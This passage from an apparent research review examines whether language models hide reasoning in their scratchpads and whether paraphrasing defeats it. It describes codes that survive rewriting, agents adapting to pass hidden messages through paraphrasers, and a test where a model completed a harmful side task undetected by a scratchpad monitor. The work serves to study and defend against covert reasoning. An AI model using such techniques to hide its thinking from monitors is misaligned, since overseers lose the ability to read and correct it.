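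Two further runs measured how much the scratchpad contributed. One copy learned from empty scratchpads, so it answered immediately. Another learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it thousands of forward passes but no useful text. Both did poorly. Reasoning in a scratchpad raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, so accuracy had plenty of room to fall, unlike in most of the 2023 test.

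The counting run suggests that extra forward passes alone don't explain the benefit, in line with the 2023 result for rows of dots. This may not hold for newer models. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that some models benefit from meaningless tokens on mathematics problems, including generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. A model could pad its scratchpad to get more computation. A rewrite of similar length would preserve most of that benefit, so a rewriting test would miss it. But padding stores no intermediate results in the text, so it can't extend a chain of dependent steps the way hidden reasoning could.

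### Could a code have survived the rewriting?

The main objection, which a reader raised when Roger published the results, is that the copy trained on rewrites never has its own text rewritten. If the paraphraser had replaced one code with another through one-to-one substitution, the copy could have learned the new code from its training examples, then written and read it without interference during the test. Training on the correct final answers would also have encouraged the copy to pick up any pattern that helped predict them. The two copies could therefore score the same even if the original model used a code that survived paraphrasing.

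Roger agreed that this was a concern and replied with an estimate. From reading the rewrites, he judged that they had standardised a good deal of the text, and sampling at temperature 1 had added random variation. He would be very surprised if this had destroyed less than 20% of any code in the wording. If it destroyed exactly 20%, the loss in accuracy would show about a fifth of what the code was contributing:

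hidden contribution ≤ accuracy gap ÷ share of the code destroyed.

This gave an upper limit of about 7 points, compared with the gap of more than 50 between reasoning and not reasoning. Working backwards, the measured gap between the two copies must have been about 1.4 points. The limit depends heavily on both inputs:

| Gap between the two copies | Limit if rewriting destroyed 50% of the code | 20% | 10% |
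|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points (implied by Roger's estimate) | 2.8 points | 7 points | 14 points |
| 4.2 points (allowing for sampling error) | 8.4 points | 21 points | 42 points |
| 5 points | 10 points | 25 points | 50 points |

Roger said that a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, because most of the reasoning might then be hidden. Sampling error alone makes it hard to rule out a gap nearly that large in the middle row. Roger put the standard error of each score at about 1 point, so if the two scores are treated as independent, the gap could be as high as 4.2 points at 95% confidence. The true range is probably narrower because both copies answered the same questions, and the similar results with other base models also make a large gap less likely.

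The formula also assumes that a code loses its value in proportion to how much of it the paraphraser destroys. A code that repeated every result several times could lose 20% of its signals and still work almost perfectly. The 20% figure is also a judgement based on reading samples. A developer could measure it by planting a known code in some scratchpads, running them through the same paraphraser, and counting how much survives, although a code that arose in training might survive at a different rate.

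Roger also acknowledged that the first few steps of visible reasoning might produce most of the 50-point benefit. In that case, a small gain in accuracy could reflect a large amount of hidden reasoning, and comparing 7 points with 50 would be too reassuring. He was not alarmed, because he considered a model most dangerous if its thoughts can be independent of what its scratchpad appears to discuss, and he thought a 7-point contribution fell well short of that.

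The estimate covers only codes in the wording. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that a faithful paraphrase keeps any signal that is part of the meaning, so equal accuracy might mean that the second copy had inherited the code intact. The paper concludes that training on paraphrases is a poor way to evaluate hidden reasoning, whatever the result.

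That verdict is too harsh for codes in the wording, where a near-zero gap limits how much the code could contribute. The critique is also based on codes that the researchers planted, and they accept that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier for a paraphraser to damage. Their experiments therefore show only that paraphrasing can fail. Roger was more worried about codes in the meaning than in the wording, but guessed that the models of the time used little of either. He had no test for codes in the meaning, and rewriting the text can't test for them.

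### Tests on newer models

Anthropic has made the experiment part of its checks on new models. The system cards (the reports a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) both include a section on ruling out encoded content in the scratchpad. In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card clarifying that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to conceal its reasoning.

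In April 2026 Anthropic reported a rewriting test on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model. The researchers took 9,000 mathematics transcripts without tool use from the model's reinforcement learning and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite them. As in Roger's experiment, they trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the rewrites. They removed everything from the final replies except the boxed answer, so neither copy could learn from an explanation there. They then tested both copies on an internal mathematics benchmark, with 16 attempts at each question.

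Anthropic describes the two copies' accuracy as very similar. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card, gives the plotted values as about 86.4% to 86.6% for both, compared with 16.3% for a copy trained on empty scratchpads. The scratchpad therefore raised accuracy by about 70 points, and rewriting it changed accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points. By Roger's formula, if rewriting destroyed only 20% of a code, the code contributed about 1 point, before allowing for sampling error. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 result because the gap is smaller and the model is far more capable.

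Anthropic concludes that humans could probably understand most of the information the model uses on mathematics problems. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the model doesn't rely on information that Sonnet 4 would remove when paraphrasing. Sonnet 4 could keep a detail because it is part of the text's meaning, even if no human reader would realise what the detail was for. Anthropic's other evidence is that the scratchpads looked consistently readable and used the same ordinary language as the model's replies. This is evidence against openly illegible text, but not against hidden reasoning, which would also look readable.

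The researchers used an earlier checkpoint because the test takes a lot of resources. They expect the final model to give similar results, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and they think hidden reasoning would emerge gradually. This is plausible but untested. Schulz and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning and found that accuracy on one kind of hidden reasoning rose from chance to perfect within about twenty training steps, although they had rewarded that reasoning directly.

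Anthropic also warns that a model without hidden reasoning may still leave out things a monitor needs to know. In one set of tests, researchers told Mythos Preview to carry out a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor that could read its scratchpad. It succeeded undetected in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6. When given more room to think, Opus 4.6 usually mentioned the side task in its scratchpad and the monitor caught it. Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the main task. Paraphrasing can't help in such cases, because the scratchpad contains no hidden information to remove.

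Outside researchers can't easily repeat the experiment on a closed model, because it requires the base model and a large collection of unedited scratchpads. Results for these models therefore depend on what their developers choose to test and publish. Mythos Preview is also no longer the newest frontier model, and a result for one model doesn't carry over to a successor that has had more reinforcement learning or to another company's model.

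### Can models reason covertly when asked?

Another way to judge whether models hide their reasoning is to test whether they can. If a model fails to reason covertly even when researchers ask it to and tell it how, it is less likely to be doing so unprompted.

Models prompted to reason covertly mostly fail. In *NEST*, current frontier models that tried to solve one problem while appearing to answer another did no better than when they wrote meaningless filler before answering. Schulz and colleagues found the exceptions described earlier, succeeding with fine-tuning in some cases and with a task full of arbitrary choices. Models struggle to reason even in codes they use openly. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) tested up to 10 models on 28 ciphers and found that accuracy often dropped, especially with lesser-known ciphers.

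The cipher result also shows why being able to read a code is weak evidence of being able to reason in it. The models could translate ciphered text into English accurately, but many of them lost accuracy on mathematics problems when they had to reason in the cipher. They tended to reason better in ciphers that were more common in the text they had learned from, and more fine-tuning helped only slowly. A code that a model invented during training would not appear in that text, so the model would start at a disadvantage when reasoning in it.

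These studies agree with the rewriting tests, and they have different weaknesses. A rewriting test covers a model's normal work but can miss a code that survives paraphrasing. Prompting and fine-tuning avoid that problem, but they mostly test codes that researchers thought of, and a long training run might produce one that suits the model better. Schulz and colleagues note that they tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest of their methods, and used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on less capable models. Within each method, the more capable models were the ones that succeeded.

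Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model, and they give three possible explanations. Current training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over their scratchpads, or the skill may be hard to learn. The first could change quickly if a developer began penalising what models write in their scratchpads. The other two depend on capability and could weaken as models improve.

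The rewriting tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview covered only mathematics, where a model has little to conceal and each step tightly constrains the next. Agents that write software make many choices that hardly affect the result, such as variable names, and Schulz and colleagues think these deserve particular scrutiny. The Mythos Preview test excluded every transcript with tool use, so it provides no direct evidence about such agents.

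## Do the defences hold when the model is trained with them?

A developer can run the paraphraser during training, during deployment, or both. The rewriting procedure is the same, but the timing affects which habits training rewards.

If the scratchpad is paraphrased only after training, then training never rewarded the model for getting a code past the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt's 3-bit figure fits this case best, because they assumed the model had finished training. But nothing has kept the scratchpad in ordinary language during training. If the model has come to depend on private shorthand, the paraphraser will damage it and accuracy will fall, which gives the developer a reason to switch the paraphraser off.

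If the scratchpad is paraphrased only during training, the developer avoids the delay and expense of paraphrasing after deployment, and hopes the model has learned to write plainly. But nothing removes hidden information once the model is deployed, and a code that survived paraphrasing in training will probably work at least as well without it.

Rewriting at both times avoids these two problems and gets the model used to working from rewritten text. However, the model then has all of training to adapt to the paraphraser that is supposed to restrain it.

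### Why training with a paraphraser might help

Suppose a model starts writing "do the usual swap" for a particular algebraic step. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't penalise this, because the reward depends on the answer. But a paraphraser might reword the phrase incorrectly or leave it out. The model would then continue from a garbled step, get more answers wrong and receive less reward, so training would push it back towards describing the step in full. Schulz argues that paraphrasing during training could prevent drift towards a private language in this way. It could also discourage codes in the wording, since a choice between synonyms brings no extra reward if the paraphraser scrambles it.

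Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested penalising a model during training if its results depend on how its scratchpad is phrased. He worries that language models, like image classifiers, already respond to some patterns that people can't read, and that training will strengthen any that help. Rewarding text for looking readable wouldn't prevent this, because a reader can miss the patterns. Paraphrasing might, but only if the paraphraser can express the same content in enough ways and can't be steered by unusual inputs.

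### Why it might backfire

The same reward also favours any hidden information that gets through. A code that survives rewriting one time in ten can still produce slightly more correct answers than no code, and thousands of training updates could make it more robust. According to Schulz, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) found that two models could learn to pass hidden information through a paraphraser when trained directly to do so. This result doesn't show how likely the problem is in practice, because training a model to solve problems doesn't directly reward hiding anything, and hidden messages are easier to learn than hidden reasoning.

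AI agents can adapt to paraphrasing even without further training. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), adding a paraphraser after agents had established hidden communication cut the recovery rate from 98.8% to 45%, but agents that faced paraphrasing from the start reached 75% to 87.5%. Only three games tested paraphrasing from the start, and the paraphraser was another copy of the agents' model, which is a poor choice for a defence.

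Training with a paraphraser should therefore work better against illegible text, which the paraphraser will garble, than against a code in the text's meaning, which it will preserve.

### Adding or changing the paraphraser after training

One remedy is to train without a paraphraser and add it only when the model is used. Schulz argues that if accuracy holds up, this gives some confidence that the model isn't relying on encoded reasoning. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the interruptions alone can lower accuracy. The developer might also repeat training until one version tolerates the paraphraser, which would select for codes that survive it. But that pressure is much weaker than training against the paraphraser, since picking the best of 16 versions provides at most 4 bits of information.

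If training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning, Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards. A code that depends on the first paraphraser's quirks, such as a word it never changes, might then fail. But both paraphrasers have to preserve the meaning, so a code carried by the meaning could survive the change, as in Zhou and May's test on science questions. Schulz proposes both remedies without citing a test of either.

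A developer could also keep training the paraphraser as the reasoning model changes. In the coin-flip experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, the paraphraser learned to expose a code the researchers had planted. That result doesn't show which model would come out ahead if both kept learning.

### Separate models for reasoning and answering

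Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed dividing the work between two models in 2024, under the name "Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser". (A shoggoth is a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and a joking name for a raw language model.) Schulz describes the arrangement as follows:

1. A reasoning model, the "shoggoth", reads the question and writes a scratchpad.
2. A frozen paraphraser produces several rewrites of it.
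3. An answering model, the "face", reads the question and one of the rewrites, then answers.
4. Training updates the reasoning and answering models according to the quality of the answer, but leaves the paraphraser unchanged.

Using separate models for the scratchpad and the answer addresses a problem that paraphrasing alone does not. When the same weights produce both, training the answer can change the scratchpad. Schulz cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output could also suppress the subject in its scratchpad, while the cheating continued. Separate weights prevent this spillover, but another kind remains. A scratchpad that discusses cheating makes an answer that mentions it more likely, so if the penalty for the answer also trains the reasoning model, that model can still learn to avoid the subject.

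The arrangement is less secure against hidden codes. The reasoning and answering models learn together and only the paraphraser is frozen, so the two models could develop a shared code that survives rewriting. Mathew and colleagues' models learned to hide information in a similar situation, though they were rewarded for hiding it, while Kokotajlo's would be rewarded for good answers. Schulz says Marks and colleagues have partially demonstrated the design, but that is far from showing that it resists such codes.

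Demski called the idea a great science experiment but doubted that it made sense as a safety method for deployment. As he understood it, Kokotajlo expected the answering model to learn some censorship or mild deception, which the scratchpad would still reveal. Demski objected that training would also reward the reasoning model for thoughts that helped a deceptive answering model, and that the reasoning model might keep this skill after the developer discarded the answering model. He also thought companies would have a strong financial incentive to do little about whatever they found. Still, he thought a lie detector that worked only some of the time was better than none.

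### Handing over to a frozen model

Another approach is to have the reasoning model write for a frozen model, which can't learn a new code. In a 2024 proposal by Caleb Biddulph, the model under training begins the scratchpad and a frozen model takes over at a random point. Training updates the first model only on the last step it wrote before the handover. Without this restriction, the model could learn to leave signals in earlier steps for its own later steps. In October 2025, Schulz said the proposal had not yet been implemented and warned that it could impair learning.

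Demski suggested that the first model might find strange inputs that steer the frozen one. Another participant in the discussion thought this unlikely within a single step, because plain text would usually be the best way to convey information. Demski was unsure. He thought it would depend on how long the steps were and how easy such inputs were to find, and that researchers could test this.

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Beyond Correctness*, though they aimed to make reasoning more reliable, not to prevent concealment. They cut each scratchpad at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller frozen model finish it. The reasoning model received a reward if the frozen model reached the correct answer, plus a smaller reward for answering correctly itself. With Qwen2.5-7B, this training led to slightly higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement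 learning.

Late in ordinary reinforcement learning, the frozen model became less able to finish the reasoning model's scratchpads, even though the reasoning model's own accuracy held steady. When the handover reward was added, the frozen model could use the scratchpads more often. This suggests that training can make reasoning less useful to other models, and that a reward can counteract this effect.

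The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the defence. It rewarded the whole scratchpad instead of only the last step before the handover, which leaves the restriction in Biddulph's proposal untested. In the main experiment, both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which might make them sensitive to the same unreadable patterns. Lee and colleagues also tried a frozen Llama model, but accuracy was 3 points lower than with the Qwen model of similar size. They did not check whether the reasoning became easier for people to follow.

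A frozen model also has to be good enough to continue the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial scratchpads from 12 models to two much smaller ones. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how well the smaller models could use its reasoning. Across all 12, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with usefulness (−0.39), although one of the most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first for usefulness. A frozen model weak enough to trust might therefore penalise good reasoning that it can't follow.

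Another difficulty is that a very capable frozen model may not need the reasoning at all. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that receiving models performed strongly on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, even without any of the first model's reasoning. On such questions, a correct answer after a handover is little evidence that the scratchpad was understandable.

### Can training limit drift without losing accuracy?

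These proposals assume that a scratchpad can stay close to ordinary language while the model gets better at its task. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine this assumption mathematically. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and here it means a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They define language drift as the average, over questions x, of

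D(P ‖ π) = Σ P(z, y | x) × log[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

where the sum runs over every possible scratchpad z and answer y. P is the probability that people would write that combination, and π is the probability that the model would. Drift is zero if the two always match. It grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people would write, and it is infinite if the model rules out something that people might write.

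Their first theorem is that this reward permits unlimited drift. The reward depends only on the answer, so a model's scratchpads can move any distance from human language without reducing it. They also prove that drift has a finite, though possibly enormous, limit under supervised fine-tuning on complete worked examples, because a model that gave the examples very low probability would do worse in training.

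A further theorem is that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model has infinite drift. Mixing a little of it into the best model allowed under a cap raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, because otherwise the capped model would not have been the best one allowed.

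The theorem doesn't establish how much reward a cap would cost. Consider a question with two possible answers and a model that writes scratchpads exactly as people do. If the chance of a correct answer is the same after every scratchpad, all the drift comes from how often the model is right:

| Model's accuracy | Drift if people are right 90% of the time | Drift if people are right 10% of the time |
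|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.21 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.53 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 99.99% | 0.86 bits | 11.5 bits |

On the easier question, a cap of 0.86 bits would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. On the harder one, the same cap would limit accuracy to about 62%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the loss probably depends on the task, and they have not yet tested this theorem experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's finding that penalising its R1-Zero model for mixing languages improved readability but reduced performance. That finding fits the theorem, but they note that bilingual people mix languages too, so the mixing may not count as drift.

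The table also shows that drift can come entirely from the answers. Sullivan and Koller respond that if a model kept human scratchpads on problems people usually get wrong, it would be writing faulty reasoning followed by correct answers, so its words must have changed meaning. But a model could also write a clear, correct solution that few people would have found, which counts as drift by their definition even though a reader could easily follow it.

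Training can also permit drift without causing it. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, and suggest that drift arises when a task requires new behaviour. They trained three small models on grade-school maths and tested how easy the scratchpads were to follow by having other models guess the final answer from part of each one. For Llama and Gemma, scratchpads were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. This supports their suggestion, but the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma answered 12% of questions correctly after reinforcement learning.

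Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also less able to follow each other's scratchpads after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each copy had changed in a different way. If larger models behave the same way, even a closely related model might paraphrase unreliably.

Neither theorem includes a paraphraser. Both also allow a model to answer correctly after any scratchpad, even a meaningless one, whereas a real model needs its scratchpad for hard problems. A paraphraser that garbles unfamiliar text could therefore still limit drift when the model relies on what it writes.

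Drift also doesn't measure concealment. A hidden code may need very little drift, even less than text that is openly illegible. Suppose people use "therefore" and "so" equally often, and a model picks the word its code requires 95% of the time. This adds about 1.2 bits of drift, compared with 5.5 bits for the honest improvement to 99% on the harder question. A cap loose enough to allow that improvement could also allow hidden codes.

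During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits a similar kind of drift. Schulz warns that this penalty could make hidden reasoning more likely, because it discourages strange language but may not discourage changes of meaning within conventional sentences.

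## What do the defences cost?

A defence can lower accuracy, raise the price of each answer and lengthen the user's wait. Reducing one of these effects doesn't necessarily reduce the others. For example, a faster paraphraser shortens the wait, but its rewrites may be no better. Most of the measurements concern rewriting, though splitting a task into separate contexts also lowered accuracy in the tests described earlier.

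### What there is to lose

The bluntest defence is to forbid the scratchpad, which removes the place where reasoning could be hidden. The resulting loss of accuracy is a useful upper reference for other defences, because there is little reason to use one that loses as much. When Zhou and May told three open-weight models to give only a final answer, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the GPQA science questions and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500.

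These figures could be too high or too low. The researchers only told the models not to reason, and allowed up to 512 tokens on MATH-500, so the models may still have done some reasoning. On the other hand, a few maths responses reached the limit before finishing and were counted as wrong.

The loss also depends heavily on the task. On three puzzles in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, a small Qwen model scored 15% to 18% without a scratchpad and 92.5% to 100% with one, but the researchers had picked the puzzles for that contrast. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports almost no difference for Gemma 2 9B on questions about anachronisms, where it scored 87.4% without a scratchpad and 87.8% with one. The smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 10 points higher on the same questions without one. When a scratchpad helps this little, a developer can drop it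 instead of paraphrasing it.

### Answer quality in the 2023 test

Roger and Greenblatt measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference answer from an older OpenAI model. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, paraphrasing answers that contained no hidden message lowered their score by 8%. On the AQUA-RAT maths questions, the drop was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that did the paraphrasing.

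Language models tend to prefer their own writing, as *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* points out, so GPT-4 may have marked some rewrites down because they no longer sounded like GPT-4. This preference can't be the whole explanation, because answers originally written by GPT-3.5-Turbo lost quality too.

As noted earlier, context-aware rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage on the maths questions and beat new working that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's answer as a hint. They also beat three other substitutes for GPT-4's working:

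- deleting the working and keeping GPT-4's final answer
- putting the same stock text in place of the working for every question
- having GPT-3.5-Turbo write new working, then swapping in GPT-4's final answer

Roger and Greenblatt ran this comparison only on maths, because the AlpacaEval scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too close to leave much advantage to preserve.

In both tests the paraphraser rewrote a finished answer once, and the judge read the result. Clumsy phrasing should matter less in a scratchpad, since users don't grade its prose, but an error introduced by the paraphraser should matter more because the model builds on it.

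### Reading a rewrite and continuing from one

Rewriting a finished scratchpad seems to reduce accuracy very little. Zhou and May removed the final answer from rewritten scratchpads and asked the model that wrote the originals to work it out from the remaining text. Accuracy stayed within about 1 point of its level with the original text. When they instead took the final answer directly from the rewrites, GPT-OSS-120B's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.4% to 92.6%, and the other three models' scores didn't fall.

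This was an easy test. A complete scratchpad usually contains the answer well before its last line, and a copy of the model that wrote each scratchpad also paraphrased it, so the paraphraser was as capable as the writer. A trusted paraphraser would normally be weaker.

Continuing from a paraphrased scratchpad is harder. The closest published trial is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). It interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through their scratchpads. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote everything up to that point. The original model then finished the problem eight times, and passed if at least five of its answers were correct.

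The models still solved most problems, but rewriting lowered maths scores more consistently than any of the six other disruptions tested, such as inserting a false mathematical fact or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. On science and logic problems, inserted noise did more harm than rewriting.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to less self-questioning in the scratchpad. In undisturbed scratchpads, about 15% of sentences questioned the preceding reasoning, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The share was about 7% in the paraphrased passages and about 8% in the text the model wrote next. The model had picked up the paraphraser's confident style and was checking its work less often.

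Paraphrasing removed some doubt that was part of the reasoning as well as the style. In one published example, the original scratchpad raises the question of whether there is a simpler method than splitting a number into its digits. The paraphrase replaces this tentative thought with a decision to use the number directly for simplicity. A paraphraser instructed to preserve uncertainty might avoid this, but the study doesn't test one.

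The researchers also added the word "Wait" straight after each disruption. On logic problems, this raised the pass rate after rewriting by 3 points when the rewrite came at the 10% mark, but by only 0.2 points at the 90% mark. A defence could use the same trick safely, because a word the software always inserts can't carry a hidden message.

The trial is a poor guide to how much the defence would reduce accuracy overall. It used only problems that every model had already solved, and accuracy might fall more on harder ones. It also rewrote each scratchpad once, whereas the defence would rewrite after every chunk. The researchers tested up to five disruptions in a row, and the strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy, but those disruptions were wrong steps, which the models could notice and correct.

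### Distraction or lost information?

Fabien Roger ran into the problem of repeated interruptions while preparing his study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points, even without any rewriting. That is about a seventh of what the model gained from having a scratchpad. It is also more than the 5-point gap that Roger said would worry him as a sign of hidden reasoning, so the format alone could mask the effect a tester was looking for. He therefore trained models on rewritten scratchpads and let them write without interruption, which barely changed accuracy.

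Daniel Kokotajlo had wanted the direct test, in which a paraphraser rewrites each chunk as the model goes along. When he saw that the exploratory trial had gone badly, he urged Roger to run a more thorough version. He also suggested following up by training the model to solve problems with a paraphraser constantly intervening, to see whether the loss went away.

Roger saw two difficulties. The first was deciding where to stop and paraphrase. A substantial paragraph contains enough text to reword, but a line may contain only an equation, and he didn't know how to divide the text cleanly without training the model to do it. The second was that each new paragraph would already imitate the paraphraser, so later rewrites would be paraphrases of paraphrases. The scratchpad might deteriorate for harmless reasons that would be hard to distinguish from worrying ones.

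He proposed two controls. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a model on scratchpads divided into tagged chunks, with a random number of the opening chunks rewritten, so the model learns to continue from rewritten text before the test. In the second, the training scratchpads have the tags but no rewriting, which removes any doubt about the format but leaves the rewritten text unfamiliar. Kokotajlo liked the second, though he still didn't see what was wrong with his own version or why the tags were necessary.

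Putting the proposals side by side shows what each could separate:

| Test during generation | Possible causes of a loss compared with an ordinary scratchpad |
|---|---|
| Tags only, no training | Unfamiliar format |
| Tags and rewriting, no training | Unfamiliar format, unfamiliar style, paraphraser's mistakes, lost hidden information |
| Tags and rewriting, after training on tags | Unfamiliar style, paraphraser's mistakes, lost hidden information |
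| Tags and rewriting, after training on rewritten chunks | Paraphraser's mistakes, lost hidden information |

Roger acknowledged that the last row, though it looks cleanest, shares a weakness with his published experiment, since the model could learn whatever version of a code survives the paraphraser. Kokotajlo's follow-up is even more prone to this because it would reward the model for getting answers right with the paraphraser in place. The amount of training needed to remove the loss might help identify its cause. Learning to tolerate a new format should take few examples, while models in other experiments needed a great deal of training to reason covertly. If the loss vanished almost at once, distraction would be the more likely cause.

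No control in the table isolates the paraphraser's mistakes. Repeating the test with a second paraphraser would help, since two unrelated models are unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* did this for its own measure, which compares the probability of the model's answer after the original scratchpad with its probability after a paraphrased one. Scores were similar when Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser. This measure also doesn't interrupt the model, because the scratchpad is already complete.

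The same paper warns that removing a scratchpad or filling it with irrelevant text may disrupt some model families more than others because of how developers trained them. A model trained heavily on one scratchpad format could appear to have hidden reasoning when the change is only unfamiliar. Comparing a model with its earlier version partly corrects for this, provided the earlier version had no hidden reasoning. Even then, the test may lose sensitivity. In models the researchers trained to use a planted code, the drop after paraphrasing was clearest early in training and tended to shrink later.

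An unfamiliar style seems to reduce performance by itself. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that small models learned less from human-written reasoning than from model-written reasoning, and that paraphrasing the human text to bring it closer to the model's own style improved the results. Those models were fine-tuned on the text rather than made to continue from a paraphrase, but the finding suggests that a paraphraser should imitate the reasoning model's usual style. A close relative of that model would imitate it best, but would also be the most likely to preserve its codes.

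### Do models notice the rewriting?

Distraction could mean that a model recognises tampering and reacts to it, or just that it writes worse after unfamiliar text. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tested whether four open-weight models could recognise tampering: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers warned each model that someone might have edited its scratchpad. In half the cases, they had replaced the first half of the scratchpad with a paraphrase. The model finished the problem and then said whether it thought anyone had edited the scratchpad.

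The models did little better than guessing at spotting changes to scratchpads, and sometimes worse. They did no better with their own scratchpads than with other models'. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that one step was a paraphrase and asked which one. The models found it less than 10% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions. They located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

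In one of the rare successes, Kimi K2.5 identified a paraphrased step because that step was the only one in the list without the phrase "This means". A defence that rewrites every chunk in the same style would remove that contrast from the older text, though each new chunk would still differ from the rewritten ones before it.

When the researchers gave no warning, the models didn't mention anything odd, even when the second half of a scratchpad was removed or swapped for another model's. So the accuracy losses that von Recum and colleagues measured probably didn't come from models suspecting that their scratchpads had been altered. A model can adopt a paraphraser's overconfident style without any sign of noticing it.

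Low detection should reassure a developer who worries that a model might behave differently if it detects the defence. But the result covers models as released, and a model trained with a paraphraser would have many chances to learn to recognise rewritten text. The researchers also couldn't test the leading closed models, because outside users can't insert text into those models' scratchpads.

### Price and delay

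Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output would add 5% to the price. The delay was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4 in October 2023, so a paraphrase of the same length added about 50% to the generation time.

Those models are long out of date, but the estimates depend only on ratios, so a developer can redo them with current prices and speeds:

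added price ≈ (paraphraser's price to read a token + its price to write one) ÷ reasoning model's price to write one

added delay ≈ reasoning model's speed ÷ paraphraser's speed

Paraphrasing adds 20% to the price if reading and writing a token with the paraphraser costs a fifth as much as writing one with the reasoning model. It adds 25% to the time if the paraphraser is four times as fast as the reasoning model. A paraphraser as large as the reasoning model would more than double the price and roughly double the time. Both price and delay therefore rise if a developer needs a stronger paraphraser to handle difficult text.

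The formulas describe a single rewrite of a whole text. Rewriting in chunks adds a fixed overhead at each pause, while the software sends the text across and the paraphraser reads its instructions. Suppose a model writes a 20,000-token scratchpad at 100 tokens per second, which takes 200 seconds, and each pause has half a second of overhead:

| Paraphraser's speed | Added delay with 2,000-token chunks | Added delay with 200-token chunks |
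|---|---|---|
| Same as the reasoning model | 205 seconds (103%) | 250 seconds (125%) |
| Twice as fast | 105 seconds (53%) | 150 seconds (75%) |
| Ten times as fast | 25 seconds (13%) | 70 seconds (35%) |

Short chunks leave less room for uninterrupted hidden reasoning, but they require more pauses, which account for most of the delay when the paraphraser is fast. The paraphraser could start on a chunk's first sentences while the reasoning model was still writing the rest, but it would then have to choose its wording before seeing the whole chunk.

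Paraphrasing the scratchpad in chunks can also raise the price. A context-aware paraphraser has to reread the question for each chunk. With a 500-token question and 100 chunks, it reads 50,000 tokens of repeated questions to paraphrase a scratchpad of only 20,000. If it also reads everything written so far, to keep names and notation consistent, the total grows by nearly a million tokens. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, and providers often discount repeated text, but the 5% estimate doesn't include any of this extra reading.

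Rewriting may affect price most by changing how much the reasoning model writes. Von Recum and colleagues say rewriting shortens scratchpads by about 60% for most models, but their published averages are more mixed. Three of the nine models wrote about 60% less, four wrote 22% to 44% less, and two wrote 238% and 331% more. The model with the 331% increase wrote several times as much after every kind of disruption, so rewriting probably didn't cause its increase. The counts leave out inserted text, and if that includes the rewritten passage, the scratchpads shrank less than reported. Still, a model that writes three times as much costs far more than the paraphraser does.

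### Text that has to stay exact

Roger and Greenblatt expected the loss in quality to be negligible for many kinds of work, including programming, planning, maths, medicine and law, where large models are useful mainly for insights that a reader can follow. They expected a real loss where the wording is the product, as in poetry or editing a text for clarity. They didn't measure the loss in either case. Paraphrasing only the scratchpad doesn't change the final poem directly, but it would reword any lines the model drafts there.

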